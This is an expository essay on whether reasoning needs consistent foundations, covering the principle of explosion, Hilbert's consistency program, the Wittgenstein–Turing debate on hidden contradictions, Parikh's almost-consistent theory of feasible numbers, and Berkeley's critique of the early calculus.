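# Whether reasoning agents need consistent foundations to reason usefully

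## What does it mean for a theory to be inconsistent, and why is that thought fatal?

A theory is inconsistent when it proves both a statement and its negation. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, one such contradiction makes every statement provable. An inconsistent theory would then be useless, because anyone who consulted it could get any answer to any question. In practice, though, people can reason usefully despite inconsistencies. Mathematicians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries got right answers from infinitesimals, which they treated as zero in one line and nonzero in another. Hospitals rely on databases with conflicting entries, and few people have entirely consistent beliefs.

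Researchers who study consistent foundations ask how far good reasoning depends on freedom from contradiction, and whether a reasoner, human or artificial, has to prove that freedom before relying on its own conclusions. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem complicates the second question, because it shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove the usual formula for its own consistency.

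### The basic terms

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them by stated rules. For example, a theory with the axioms "every metal conducts electricity" and "copper is a metal" also contains the theorem "copper conducts electricity". It contains many less interesting theorems too, such as "copper conducts electricity or the Moon is made of cheese". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The proof of "copper conducts electricity" has three lines, the two axioms followed by the conclusion.

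Nearly all of mathematics follows the rules of classical logic, in which every statement, such as "copper is a metal", is either true or false and never both, whether or not anybody knows which.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove both a statement and its negation. The copper theory is consistent, but adding "copper does not conduct electricity" as a third axiom would make it inconsistent. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, and the copper theory is also sound. If its first axiom were instead "every metal sticks to a magnet", it would prove that copper sticks to a magnet. That is false, so the theory would no longer be sound, but it would still be consistent. Every sound theory is consistent, because one statement in any contradictory pair is false, but a consistent theory can have false axioms.

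A theory is trivial if it proves every statement in its language. A trivial theory of copper would prove that copper is a gas, that copper is not a gas, and every other sentence its vocabulary can express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* treats inconsistency as a structural feature that may deserve repair or further study, but triviality as a disastrous failure. In classical logic, however, a theory is inconsistent if and only if it is trivial, as a four-line proof shows.

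### How a contradiction proves everything

Let A be any statement that a theory proves along with its negation, and let B be any statement at all.

1. A. (The theory proves this.)
2. A or B. (From line 1, by disjunction introduction.)
3. Not A. (The theory proves this too.)
4. B. (From lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism.)

Disjunction introduction is the inference from "A" to "A or B", where B can be any statement. It seems harmless because an "or" statement is true whenever at least one side is true, and A is already given. Disjunctive syllogism is the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". People use it constantly: if the keys are in the coat or the car, and they are not in the coat, they are in the car. Given both "A" and "not A", the first rule takes "A" to "A or B", and the second uses "not A" to reach "B". Since B can be any statement, the same steps prove "not B" and everything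 else. Logicians call this explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet*, "from a contradiction, anything".

The derivation also relies on two assumptions so ordinary that they aren't written as lines in the proof. The first is that a conclusion can be used as a premise, as line 2 is in line 4. The second is that A and not A can be combined as one body of information, even if they came from different sources. Anyone who wants to keep contradictory premises without explosion, as the designers of paraconsistent logics do, has to reject one of the two rules or one of these two assumptions.

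Something does seem to go wrong between lines 2 and 4. In the keys example, we have a reason to believe "coat or car" that does not depend on the keys being in the coat, such as the owner always leaving them in one of the two places. In the derivation, the only support for "A or B" is A. Line 3 negates A, which removes that support, yet we still use "A or B" to derive B in line 4.

A second argument for explosion does not use the four-line proof. Suppose an argument is valid whenever it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. In classical logic no situation makes both A and not A true. So no situation makes them both true and B false, and the argument from A and not A to B is valid, whatever B is. This is persuasive only if that is what "follows from" means, and logicians have long disagreed about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent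 Logic* (1996), the twelfth-century logician Peter Abelard considered this account but preferred one on which the sense of the premises must contain the sense of the conclusion. A and not A do not contain an arbitrary B, so explosion fails on his account. A rival school, the followers of Adam of the Little Bridge, accepted the truth-based account along with its odd results. One of them, William of Soissons, found the four-line argument now usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. In the late fifteenth century the Cologne School rejected explosion by rejecting disjunctive syllogism.

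Scholars disagree about how old the rule is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed it. Tkaczyk (2024), in *The Principle of Explosion in the Stoic Logic*, argues that Stoic logic was already explosive, since any sentence can be derived in it from a sentence and its negation. Explosion became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when George Boole, Gottlob Frege and others gave logic a mathematical form.

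Working mathematicians do not treat explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything, as a source of reasons to believe things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the philosopher Mark Colyvan's mock proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. Consider the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. It both is and is not a member of itself; therefore the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who founded the school of relevant logic, held that a journal would reject any such paper because its essential steps provide no reason to believe the conclusion. A classical logician can agree with the rejection and still keep the rule. The inference is valid, but the premises cannot both be true, so the proof establishes nothing and the right response is to give up a premise. That is a good answer for a mathematician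 who can change the axioms and start again, but it is less help to someone who has to act before finding out which premise is false.

### A patient record

Suppose that a hospital holds the following six entries on a patient.

| Symbol | Entry |
|---|---|
| A | The patient is allergic to the standard drug. |
| not A | The patient is not allergic to the standard drug. |
| not A or B | If the patient is allergic, use the other drug. |
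| O | The patient's blood type is O. |
| D | The patient is diabetic. |
| not D or S | If the patient is diabetic, test the blood sugar. |

The letters keep these meanings from here on. The two conditional instructions appear as disjunctions because, in classical logic, "if A then B" and "not A or B" are both false only when A is true and B is false. The clash over the allergy could have an ordinary cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists data-entry mistakes and the merging of several sources as two common ways that contradictions get into a computer's stored information.

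Some of what follows from the record is just what the hospital wants. The entry D rules out the first half of "not D or S", which leaves S, so somebody should test the patient's blood sugar. That step is disjunctive syllogism. But the same rule yields this:

1. A. (Entry.)
2. A or not O. (Disjunction introduction.)
3. Not A. (Entry.)
4. Not O. (Disjunctive syllogism.)

Suppose a record lists a patient's blood type as both O and not O. In classical logic, any statement follows from this contradiction, including that the blood type is AB, that the patient needs no blood sugar test, and that the patient is three hundred years old. A program that answered queries by unrestricted classical proof could answer "yes" when asked about each of these claims.

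A nurse reading the record would instead keep using the blood type, test the blood sugar, and withhold the standard drug until somebody had repeated the allergy test. She is not being careless about logic, because the two entries conflict only about an allergy, and that conflict has no bearing on the blood type.

The nurse's good sense is harder to turn into a rule than it looks. The dispute doesn't affect O, D, or S, which depends on D. It does affect B, the instruction to use the other drug, because B follows from A and an undisputed rule, but the record also contains not A. The nurse will probably act on B anyway, because the other drug is safer if the allergy is real. That decision relies on a judgement about possible harms that is not in the six entries. A workable method for reasoning from this record therefore has to derive O and S, block "not O", and handle B in a defensible way.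 Rejecting disjunctive syllogism would stop the explosion, but the case for the patient's blood sugar test also depends on that rule.

### What people mean by foundations

The word "foundations" covers at least three things, and explosion affects them differently.

"Foundations" can mean the axioms of a theory. Explosion, the classical rule that everything follows from a contradiction, applies fully in this sense, because a theory by definition contains everything that follows from its axioms. If the logic is classical and the axioms contradict each other, the theory is trivial, meaning it contains every statement in its language, whether or not anyone has noticed the contradiction.

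"Theory" can also mean the information that a system stores. A database holds a finite list of entries, and its software computes only some of their consequences. The six entries of the patient record are not trivial in themselves, but they become dangerous when a program searches for classical proofs from them. Cleaning the data first does not always remove the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the techniques for doing so have limited applicability and cannot guarantee a consistent result, because no general algorithm detects logical falsehood.

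People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. They hold some opinions more firmly than others, and they can suspend one while acting on another. David Hume confessed in 1740 that he was lost in a "labyrinth", unable either to correct his former opinions or to make them consistent. The logicians Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remark that it is no good telling Hume that if all his opinions were true, every sentence would be true. He already knew that some of them were wrong, and that was what distressed him. The encyclopedia also takes from Alan Weir the case of a political leader who believes that war is always wrong, but whose country must go to war or people will die. She would reason very badly if she concluded that, since she was doing wrong in any case, she might as well bomb civilians.

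An argument about one of these three does not automatically apply to the others. A proof that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent would not show that the hospital's files are consistent, and the nurse's tolerance of a disputed entry does not justify keeping a contradictory axiom in mathematics.

### Necessary, sufficient, or proved in advance

People who say that reasoning needs consistent foundations may mean any of three things. One is that useful reasoning requires consistency. The derivation of explosion supports this for a reasoner who uses all its premises at once and accepts whatever follows from them in classical logic. The nurse evidently doesn't reason this way, so it takes further argument to show that the claim applies to her.

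A consistent theory can plainly still be false about the world. Suppose that a clerk notices the contradiction in the patient record and deletes A. The record is now consistent, but if the patient is in fact allergic, it is also more dangerous, because the contradiction at least gave the nurse a warning. The German mathematician David Hilbert (1926), in *On the infinite*, made the same point about geometry: Euclid's system is consistent, but only observation and experiment can settle whether real space is Euclidean. In pure mathematics, however, he considered consistency sufficient. In *Mathematical Problems*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, Hilbert (1900) maintained that to prove a concept free of contradiction is to prove that it exists mathematically, and that such a proof would be enough to justify accepting, for example, the complete system of real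 numbers.

The remaining claim is that one must prove consistency in advance, and Hilbert was its great advocate. The second of the problems he set out in Paris was to prove that the axioms of arithmetic, in which he included the theory of the real numbers, can never lead to contradictory results. For geometry, he could interpret points and lines by means of numbers, so that any contradiction in the geometry would reappear in arithmetic. This shows that geometry is consistent only on the assumption that arithmetic is. There was no more basic theory in which to interpret arithmetic, so it needed a direct proof. Hilbert knew that other sciences manage without one. A physicist who adds a new hypothesis trusts experiment or physical intuition to reveal whether it fits the old ones, but Hilbert thought this inadmissible in the rigorous construction of a theory.

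Consistency became an urgent question when mathematicians discovered contradictions in set theory, above all the paradox that Bertrand Russell found in Frege's system. Hilbert described its effect on mathematicians as "downright catastrophic". Definitions and methods of deduction that everyone taught and used had led to absurdity. This had happened once before, with the paradoxes of the infinitesimal calculus, and fixing the known paradoxes would not rule out new ones. In a 1917 address, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert asked for a demonstration that contradictions are "absolutely impossible" in every field of knowledge that has axioms.

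In the 1920s, Hilbert developed a plan to write all of mathematics in a formal language, so that every proof would be a finite arrangement of symbols that anyone could inspect. Mathematicians would then use the simplest and least doubtful kind of reasoning, such as comparing one row of strokes with another, to show that no proof ends in the formula "1 ≠ 1". Ruling out that one formula would be enough because, by explosion, any contradiction in a classical theory of arithmetic would yield a proof of every formula, including "1 ≠ 1".

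*Historical Notes*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, pairs the demand for consistency with Hilbert's other conviction, that every well-phrased question in an axiomatised theory can be answered in a finite number of logical steps. An inconsistent classical theory meets this second condition trivially, because it proves both "yes" and "no" to every question. A theory's answers are therefore worthless unless it is also consistent.

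Most logicians take Gödel's theorems to show that nobody can carry out Hilbert's plan as he conceived it. Hilbert wanted a consistency proof for the sake of certainty, not because he thought mathematics had been useless without one. By his own account, the calculus made "tremendous progress" by working with infinite systems, and the paradoxes appeared along the way.

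## Can a contradiction that nobody has found do harm?

Hilbert wanted consistency proofs because mathematicians can use a theory for years without trouble even if its axioms contradict each other. A hidden contradiction is one that follows from a theory but that nobody has yet derived. A classical theory that contains one is already trivial. In his 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people who use such a theory have little to worry about. Alan Turing, who had published his work on computability three years earlier, attended the lectures and disagreed.

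*Wittgenstein on Contradiction and Consistency* (Marion and Okada, 2013) describes two views of hidden contradictions. A realist holds that all the consequences of a set of axioms follow as soon as somebody lays the axioms down, so an undiscovered contradiction has already ruined the theory. An anti-realist holds that nothing follows until somebody infers it, so there are no hidden contradictions. Wittgenstein took roughly the anti-realist view as early as 1930. He told friends in Vienna that one can look for a contradiction only if one has a method of looking, and that otherwise it makes no sense to ask whether one will ever turn up. He also mocked the fear that a contradiction might sit in the axioms like tuberculosis until it breaks out, in a passage quoted in *Re: Wittgenstein?* (Franzen, 2003), a message to a mailing list for logicians.

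This is hard to reconcile with Wittgenstein's view of multiplication. In the 1939 lectures he called it absurd to say that we invent the result of 136 × 51 rather than find that it is 6,936. He could answer that we have a method for multiplying but none for finding contradictions. But a clerk with unlimited time could write out every possible proof from the axioms, shortest first, and would eventually reach a contradiction if there were one. This is only a partial method, because if there were no contradiction, the clerk would go on forever and never be sure.

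Wittgenstein also made the more modest claim that when a contradiction turns up, people can change the rules and keep the results they already have. This claim doesn't depend on whether contradictions exist before anyone derives them. Marion and Okada cite the logician Georg Kreisel's example of Georg Cantor's proofs about infinite sets, which still stand even though one can reproduce them in a system of Frege's that turned out to be inconsistent.

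### Turing's two objections

*Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) reconstructs the argument from the published lectures. It began with the liar paradox. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he is not lying, and from that it follows that he is. Wittgenstein replied, "Well, so what?" He held that nobody uses the sentence for anything, and that anyone who feared the contradiction would spread could decide to draw no conclusions from it.

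Turing replied that resolving to infer nothing from a contradiction would not work, because one can derive whatever one likes even without the rule that a contradiction implies everything. He was right about ordinary logic. The four-line derivation of that rule, known as explosion, uses only other rules, and the two halves of the contradiction can be many pages apart. Suppose that an engineer writes "12 × 12 = 144" on page 3 of his calculations and, through some flaw in the calculus, "12 × 12 ≠ 144" on page 90. On page 4 he notes that either 12 × 12 = 144 or the cable will hold 500 tonnes. On page 91 he concludes that the cable will hold 500 tonnes. No line has the form "A and not A", so resolving to infer nothing from such lines would not stop him.

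Wittgenstein's defenders usually answer that there are well-behaved paraconsistent logics, in which explosion fails. That is true, but the engineer who adopts one has to give up or restrict some step he uses all the time, which is much harder than Wittgenstein made it sound.

Turing's other objection was practical. Clerks might design a bridge with a system of calculation, and somebody might find a contradiction in the system after the bridge had fallen down. Turing thought a person who had learnt to multiply in Frege's symbolism could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong product.

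Wittgenstein answered that when a mistake makes a bridge fall, either the engineers had a wrong natural law, such as a wrong coefficient, or somebody multiplied wrongly. Turing seemed to believe that the calculus itself could also be wrong, which Wittgenstein thought an enormous mistake. Turing then suggested that Wittgenstein was relying on common sense to keep people out of trouble. Wittgenstein denied this, saying that any calculation can lead to something breaking, "contradiction or no contradiction".

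### Could the calculus be at fault?

Charles Chihara, a philosopher of mathematics who took Turing's side in a 1977 paper, thought the third possibility was plainly real. The engineers might follow every rule of their system correctly and still reach a false result because the rules were bad. They would find nothing wrong if they rechecked their data and retested their physics.

Matthíasson objects that this overlooks Wittgenstein's advice. If the engineers have adopted a workable rule against drawing conclusions from contradictions, then an engineer who derives the strength of a cable from a contradiction has broken the rule. He has miscalculated, and a rigorous check would catch the error just as it would catch "13 × 13 = 144". This is a fair account of engineers who have already switched to a paraconsistent logic. Turing's clerks, however, used the system as they found it. In that system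 the step from the contradiction to the cable is correct, so Chihara's third possibility still stands for them.

In a 2019 paper, Alessio Persichetti defends Wittgenstein by appealing to Wittgenstein's general view that mathematical statements are rules for describing things and do not themselves describe anything, so they cannot conflict with reality. If the bridge falls, Persichetti argues, the fault lies with the technique the engineers chose and with how they handled the contradiction. Matthíasson replies that nobody ever thought a contradiction could bring down a bridge unless someone used it to build one, and that rules for describing things still help to settle which descriptions are true. A general who is correctly told that the enemy has 10,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry, and who concludes that he faces 15,000 men, believes something false, whatever mathematics is about.

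Matthíasson's own defence concentrates on the false half of the contradiction. Suppose the engineers derive both F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) and F ≠ ma. F ≠ ma is dangerous because it is false, and it would be just as dangerous if they had never derived F = ma. So a contradiction is one more case of a wrong natural law. Matthíasson extends this argument to the mathematics that engineers apply. If they discovered that forces do not combine as vectors do, they would stop using vectors for forces, although nobody would have refuted any theorem about vectors.

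Matthíasson is right that a bridge falls because of some particular false figure. But he concedes a good deal to Chihara, because when the flaw is in the arithmetic, he has to say that the engineers chose the wrong axioms for the job, which is hard to distinguish from saying that their calculus was wrong. A contradiction also differs from a wrong coefficient in ways that an engineer would care about. Engineers need a measurement to discover that a coefficient is wrong, but a contradiction shows on paper that at least one theorem is false. And while a wrong coefficient spoils the results that depend on it, in classical logic a contradiction makes a false answer derivable for every question, including questions about other bridges.

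Vanrie (2024), in *Not a difference of opinion*, reads Wittgenstein as asking what Turing meant by his claim about disasters, and doubts that he was disputing it. Turing might have been predicting that bridges built with a contradictory calculus will fall, or making the logical observation that such a calculus permits wrong results. Vanrie argues that Turing wavers between the two, and that he appears to have explained what is wrong with contradictory calculi only because of this wavering.

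Whether or not Wittgenstein had this in mind, the distinction is useful. The rules of an inconsistent classical calculus certainly permit a wrong product, but whether clerks will ever get one depends on which of the permitted derivations they carry out. Turing gave no general reason to expect that they would stumble on a harmful one, and Wittgenstein gave none to expect that they wouldn't. So the practical dispute depends on how far the harmful derivations are from the ones that people actually perform. In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh described a theory for which one can calculate that distance.

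### Parikh's feasible numbers

*Existence and Feasibility in Arithmetic* (Parikh, 1971) opens with a puzzle from the logician Paul Bernays. Anyone can write the expression 67^(257^729), but nobody could write out the number it stands for in ordinary digits. Bernays asked what it means to claim that this string of digits exists. Parikh wanted a theory of feasible numbers, the ones people can reach in practice. This notion leads to a version of the paradox of the heap, because zero is feasible, and if n is feasible then surely n + 1 is too, yet some numbers are out of reach.

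Parikh wrote the paradox into his axioms. He began with Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, whose main tool is induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. He then added a predicate F, for "is feasible". In a simple version, the new axioms are these:

1. F(0).
2. If F(x), then F(x + 1).
3. If F(x) and y is less than x, then F(y).
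4. Not F(θ), where θ is an expression for one particular, enormous number.

The full version also makes the sum and the product of any two feasible numbers feasible.

The theory is inconsistent, because applying axiom 2 repeatedly from F(0) eventually proves F(θ), which axiom 4 denies. Induction would prove F(θ) in a few lines, since axioms 1 and 2 are the premises it needs to conclude that every number is feasible. But as Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh does not allow F in induction, so a proof has to reach F(θ) by other means. If θ is large enough, nobody could finish such a proof. Theories like this are called "almost consistent".

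Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, states Parikh's result exactly. If Π is a proof, in the theory with F, of a statement B that does not contain F, then Peano arithmetic alone proves B whenever θ is greater than f(Π). The function f depends only on certain measures of the size of Π. It is primitive recursive, which means roughly that a program can compute it using only loops whose length it fixes before they start.

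For the version without sums and products, the condition is that θ exceeds n × T, where n is the number of uses of certain axioms about F. T is a tower of exponents made of ½k(k + 1) twos with r on top. Here k is the number of steps that go from "t has property A" to "something has property A", where A involves F, and r is the number of quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") in those properties. If r is 1, T is 16 when k is 2 and 2^(2^65,536) when k is 3.

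So if Peano arithmetic is sound, any statement of arithmetic with a short enough proof in Parikh's inconsistent theory is true. This is stronger than saying that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction, since even a consistent theory can have short proofs of false statements. Parikh's theorem also rules out a short proof of a contradiction about F itself. By explosion, such a proof could be turned into a proof of 0 = 1 only a few lines longer, and Peano arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1 if it is consistent.

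### Why short proofs give true results

To see why, let θ be 10, and suppose a proof applies axiom 2 only to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 7. It assumes that if 0 is feasible then so is 1, and likewise for the steps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 7 to 8.

If "feasible" means "less than 5", axioms 1 and 4 are true, because 0 is less than 5 and 10 is not. Axiom 3 is true because anything smaller than a number below 5 is also below 5. The steps from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 hold, and so does the step from 7 to 8, because it applies only if 7 is less than 5. Axiom 2 fails only at the step from 4 to 5, which the proof never uses. If we replace F(x) with "x < 5" on every line, all the assumptions about feasibility become facts of arithmetic, and we have a proof in Peano arithmetic. Its conclusion is still B, because B does not contain F.

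Other cut-offs would also have worked. Any cut-off from 1 to 10 makes axioms 1, 3 and 4 true, and each use of axiom 2 rules out exactly one of them. The four uses in the example rule out 1, 2, 3 and 8, which leaves six. In general, if a proof applies axiom 2 n times, each time to a particular number, some cut-off remains whenever θ is greater than n. To reach a contradiction, such a proof would have to take all θ steps.

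Most proofs are shorter, because they can reason about all numbers at once. Applying "if x is feasible, so is x + 1" twice gives "if x is feasible, so is x + 2", for every x. Applying this new rule twice gives x + 4, then x + 8, and twenty doublings take the proof past a million. Before using the cut-off argument on such a proof, one has to expand its general statements into the particular steps they stand for, which can make the proof vastly longer. Parikh expanded proofs with a method due to Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and the tower T in his condition allows for the extra length.

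Carbone shows that this bound, though extravagant, is essentially the best possible. With the axiom about products, a 27-line proof shows that 65,536 is feasible. More generally, a proof of at most 10n + 7 lines shows that 2^(2^(2^n)) is feasible, so 107 lines reach 2^(2^1024). A construction by the logician Robert Solovay uses nested quantifiers to grow faster still. With suitable rules, it reaches a tower of more than n twos in a number of lines roughly proportional to n.

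### What the theorem does not cover

Suppose Turing's clerks work in Parikh's theory, with θ set to a tower of 2^1000 twos, a value that *On Feasible Numbers* (Sazonov 1995) discusses. Sazonov, quoted in *unsurveyability* (Silver 1998), puts the length of the shortest contradictory proof in such theories at more than about 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The clerks have not dropped explosion or taken any of Wittgenstein's other advice, yet their sums are as reliable as those of clerks who use ordinary arithmetic, and their bridge is as safe. A calculus can therefore be contradictory without endangering anyone who calculates with it.

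The contradiction is much easier to reach if we lower θ from the tower to 2^1000. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, so the axiom about products leads to a contradiction within a few dozen lines. Without that axiom, we could still reach one by doubling the step from n to n + 1 a thousand times. Sazonov regards this as a defect in Parikh's theory, because nobody could count to 2^1000 either, and a good theory of feasible numbers should allow us to deny that it is feasible. He keeps only the step from n to n + 1 and restricts the logic instead. In the strictest form of his proposal, a proof may not establish a general lemma and then reuse it, which blocks the repeated doubling.

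Turing's own example, Frege's system, also contains a contradiction with a short proof, since Russell's paradox takes only a few lines to derive. Parikh's theorem therefore does not protect someone who multiplies in that system. Such a person might still go a whole career without getting a wrong product, but only by never using the paradox in a calculation.

That makes the reasoner's purpose important. With θ at 2^1000, a person counting upwards would never meet the contradiction, while a person looking for it could find it in an afternoon. An engineer adding up loads has no reason to square 2 ten times and declare the result feasible, but a contractor who wants a weak cable approved does. A program that tried derivations until it found the answer its user wanted could take the same step. Parikh's bound applies to a proof no matter how it was found, so even a determined searcher is safe as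 long as all its proofs stay below the bound. But a searcher will try longer and cleverer proofs than someone doing routine sums, so it may find a contradiction that the routine work would not reach.

A searcher could also reach the contradiction by a shorter route. The argument that Parikh's theory must prove F(θ) takes only a couple of sentences, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce it in a short proof. If a reasoner accepted any statement once it had shown that its own theory proves that statement, it could accept F(θ) without the enormous proof and would have its contradiction. The theorem covers only proofs inside the theory, so it does not apply to a reasoner that adds this rule.

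Parikh could calculate a safe distance because he had put the contradiction in the theory himself. When Silver read Sazonov's remark, he reasonably asked whether any of these theories were natural rather than ad hoc. *Paraconsistent System*, a message to the same mailing list, suggests that theories whose contradictions are out of reach could be much more widespread than Parikh's original example, but this is only a conjecture. Feasible numbers can also be studied without an inconsistent theory. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, replace the vague predicate with a precise one from computer science, which counts a task as feasible if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, keeps the vagueness but accounts for it within classical logic, using unusual models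 of weak theories of arithmetic.

If a theory contains a contradiction that nobody has found, nobody knows how long the shortest proof of it is, or even that such a proof exists. Logicians have asked how hard it would be for a theory to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, and Pudlák (1986), in *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements*, found bounds on the size of proofs of such statements. Most people who rely on a theory have only its record to go on. If engineers have used a calculus for a century without finding a contradiction, they have good evidence that none lies close to their usual calculations, but much weaker evidence about derivations that nobody has had a reason to try.

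## How did the early calculus give right answers?

The early calculus contained a contradiction that mathematicians met in almost every calculation. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz found another independently in the 1670s. Both wanted to find rates of change, tangents to curves, and areas. They divided by tiny quantities, which makes sense only if the quantities are not zero, then dropped those quantities a line or two later as if they were zero.

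Newton imagined quantities as flowing, like the distance a moving point has covered, and called their speeds fluxions. Suppose x flows steadily and we want to know how fast x² grows compared with x. Following Newton, we let x increase by a small amount o.

1. x² becomes (x + o)², which is x² + 2xo + o².
2. So x² has increased by 2xo + o².
3. Dividing by o, the increase in x, gives 2x + o.
4. Now let o vanish. The answer is 2x.

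The answer is right. It implies that when x is 3, x² is growing six times as fast as x, and this can be checked with ordinary arithmetic. As x goes from 3 to 3.01, x² rises by 0.0601, which is 6.01 times as much. But step 3 is valid only if o is not zero, and step 4 treats o as zero.

Anyone who kept both assumptions, o = 0 and o ≠ 0, as premises could derive a false equation in two steps. Since o = 0, o × 1 and o × 2 are both zero and therefore equal. Since o ≠ 0, we can divide both by o, which gives 1 = 2. Parikh's theory of feasible numbers is safe to use because deriving its contradiction would take more steps than anyone could complete, but the early calculus did not have this protection.

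Leibniz worked with differences, written dx and dy, which he described as infinitely small changes in x and y. If the sides of a rectangle grow from x to x + dx and from y to y + dy, its area grows by x dy + y dx + dx dy. Leibniz kept the first two terms and dropped the last. His follower Johann Bernoulli turned this habit into a principle in 1691. As the philosopher Peter Vickers recounts, the principle was that adding an infinitely small quantity to another quantity, or subtracting it, neither increases nor decreases the other quantity.

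### Berkeley's charge

The philosopher George Berkeley attacked both versions in *The Analyst* (1734). He wanted to show that mathematicians who accepted either one had no business objecting to the mysteries of faith. His logical objection, which does not depend on that religious motive, was that anyone who rejects a supposition partway through a proof must also reject the results derived from it. Step 4 supposes that x has not increased, but the expression 2x + o was derived by supposing that it had, so the expression should be rejected too.

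Berkeley accepted that mathematicians could change their supposition about o if they started the calculation again. But if o is zero from the start, the increase in step 2 is zero, and there is nothing to divide. He noticed that the method works only because its users divide first and suppose that o is zero afterwards. He called this a most inconsistent way of arguing, which "would not be allowed of in Divinity". He also asked whether Newton's vanishing increments were "the Ghosts of departed Quantities" (passage reproduced by the Edward Worth Library, Dublin).

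Newton had tried to avoid discarding any terms. For a rectangle with sides A and B that grow by a and b, he measured the growth from half a step before to half a step after, which gives exactly aB + bA. With sides of 10 and 6 that each grow by 1, this is 10.5 × 6.5 − 9.5 × 5.5 = 16. Berkeley objected that a rectangle growing from 10 × 6 to 11 × 7 gains 17, and that Newton had lost the extra unit, the product ab, by starting from a different rectangle. He also reminded readers of Newton's own maxim that even the smallest errors must not be neglected in mathematics.

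None of this involves explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement. Berkeley objected that 2x does not follow from the premises, but under explosion it would follow, along with every other answer. By modern standards he was right about the argument as its users wrote it down, because a conclusion that rests on a temporary supposition is no longer justified once the supposition is dropped.

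### Two errors that cancel

Berkeley did not dispute the answers. "I have no Controversy about your Conclusions, but only about your Logic and Method," he wrote. He therefore had to explain how a bad argument could keep producing true conclusions, and he tried to do so using the example of the tangent to a parabola.

Take the parabola y² = x at the point where x is 4 and y is 2. The subtangent is the distance along the horizontal axis from where the tangent at that point crosses the axis to the spot directly below the point. Now let x increase by 5, to 9, so that y increases by 1, to 3. The parabola bends below the tangent, so the tangent rises by more over the same distance, 1.25. By similar triangles, the subtangent is y times the increase in x, divided by the rise of the tangent, which gives 2 × 5 / 1.25 = 8.

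Leibniz's followers assumed that a tiny piece of the curve coincides with the tangent, so they divided by dy, the rise of the curve, instead of the rise of the tangent. With the true value of dy, which is 1, this would give a subtangent of 10. But they calculated dy from the rule 2y dy = dx, which wrongly drops the square of dy and gives 1.25 for these numbers. That is the rise of the tangent, so the second error cancelled the first.

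For the parabola y² = px, the tangent rises by dy + z, where z is the gap between tangent and curve. The curve's equation gives dy = p dx/2y − (dy)²/2y, so the rule that drops the square overstates dy by (dy)²/2y. Berkeley proved that z is also (dy)²/2y, so leaving out z cancels this error and gives the correct subtangent, 2x.

An increase of 5 is not infinitely small. Berkeley stressed that the errors cancel just as exactly when the differences are a foot or a yard long, so the smallness of the rejected term cannot explain why the answer is right. This is a good argument against Bernoulli's principle.

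The curve y = x² looked like a counterexample to Berkeley's claim that two errors cancel, because the calculation seems to contain only one. A line through the points on the curve at x and x + v meets the x-axis at a distance of x²/(2x + v) from (x, 0). Dropping v gives x/2, the true subtangent. Berkeley found a second error in the assumption that this line is a tangent. The line cuts the curve twice, so the calculated distance is too short for a tangent, and dropping v lengthens it by exactly the missing amount.

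*George Berkeley*, a page by mathematicians at Bar-Ilan University, objects that Berkeley's explanation is circular. To find z, Berkeley used a theorem about tangents to parabolas from the Greek geometer Apollonius, which already contains the answer the calculus was supposed to produce. For any curve, the error from treating the curve as straight is the tangent's rise minus the curve's rise, and the error from dropping terms is the calculated rise minus the curve's rise. These errors are equal exactly when the calculated rise is the tangent's, which means the method has found the right tangent. So Berkeley correctly described what happens when the method succeeds, but he gave no way to predict whether it would succeed on a curve that Apollonius had not studied.

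### A procedure that needs no beliefs

Vickers offers a simpler account of why the early calculus succeeded. In *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, a review of Vickers's book of that title, Bangu (2014) explains that the account depends on separating the calculus as an algorithm from the justification people gave for it. To follow the algorithm, the user expands the expression, subtracts, divides by o, and strikes out whatever still contains o. These steps are instructions, which are neither true nor false, so they cannot contradict each other the way "o = 0" and "o ≠ 0" do. Vickers requires only that the algorithm never give wrong results and never give different results for the same input. He holds that the early calculus met both conditions.

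This avoids the proof that 1 = 2, which needs the belief that o is zero, since that belief can be used at any point, including before the division. Someone who just follows the instructions strikes out o only at the end and never has to decide what it is.

Vickers thinks philosophers have greatly exaggerated the amount of inconsistency in science, and he doubts that the inventors of calculus believed a contradiction. According to Bangu, Vickers points out that Newton had a justification almost identical to the modern one in terms of limits, though Newton did not publish it for many years. Leibniz denied, especially in private letters, that he was committed to the existence of infinitesimals, and he seems to have regarded them as useful fictions. Bernoulli is more likely to have believed a contradiction, but he paid little attention to justification and wanted to get on with solving problems.

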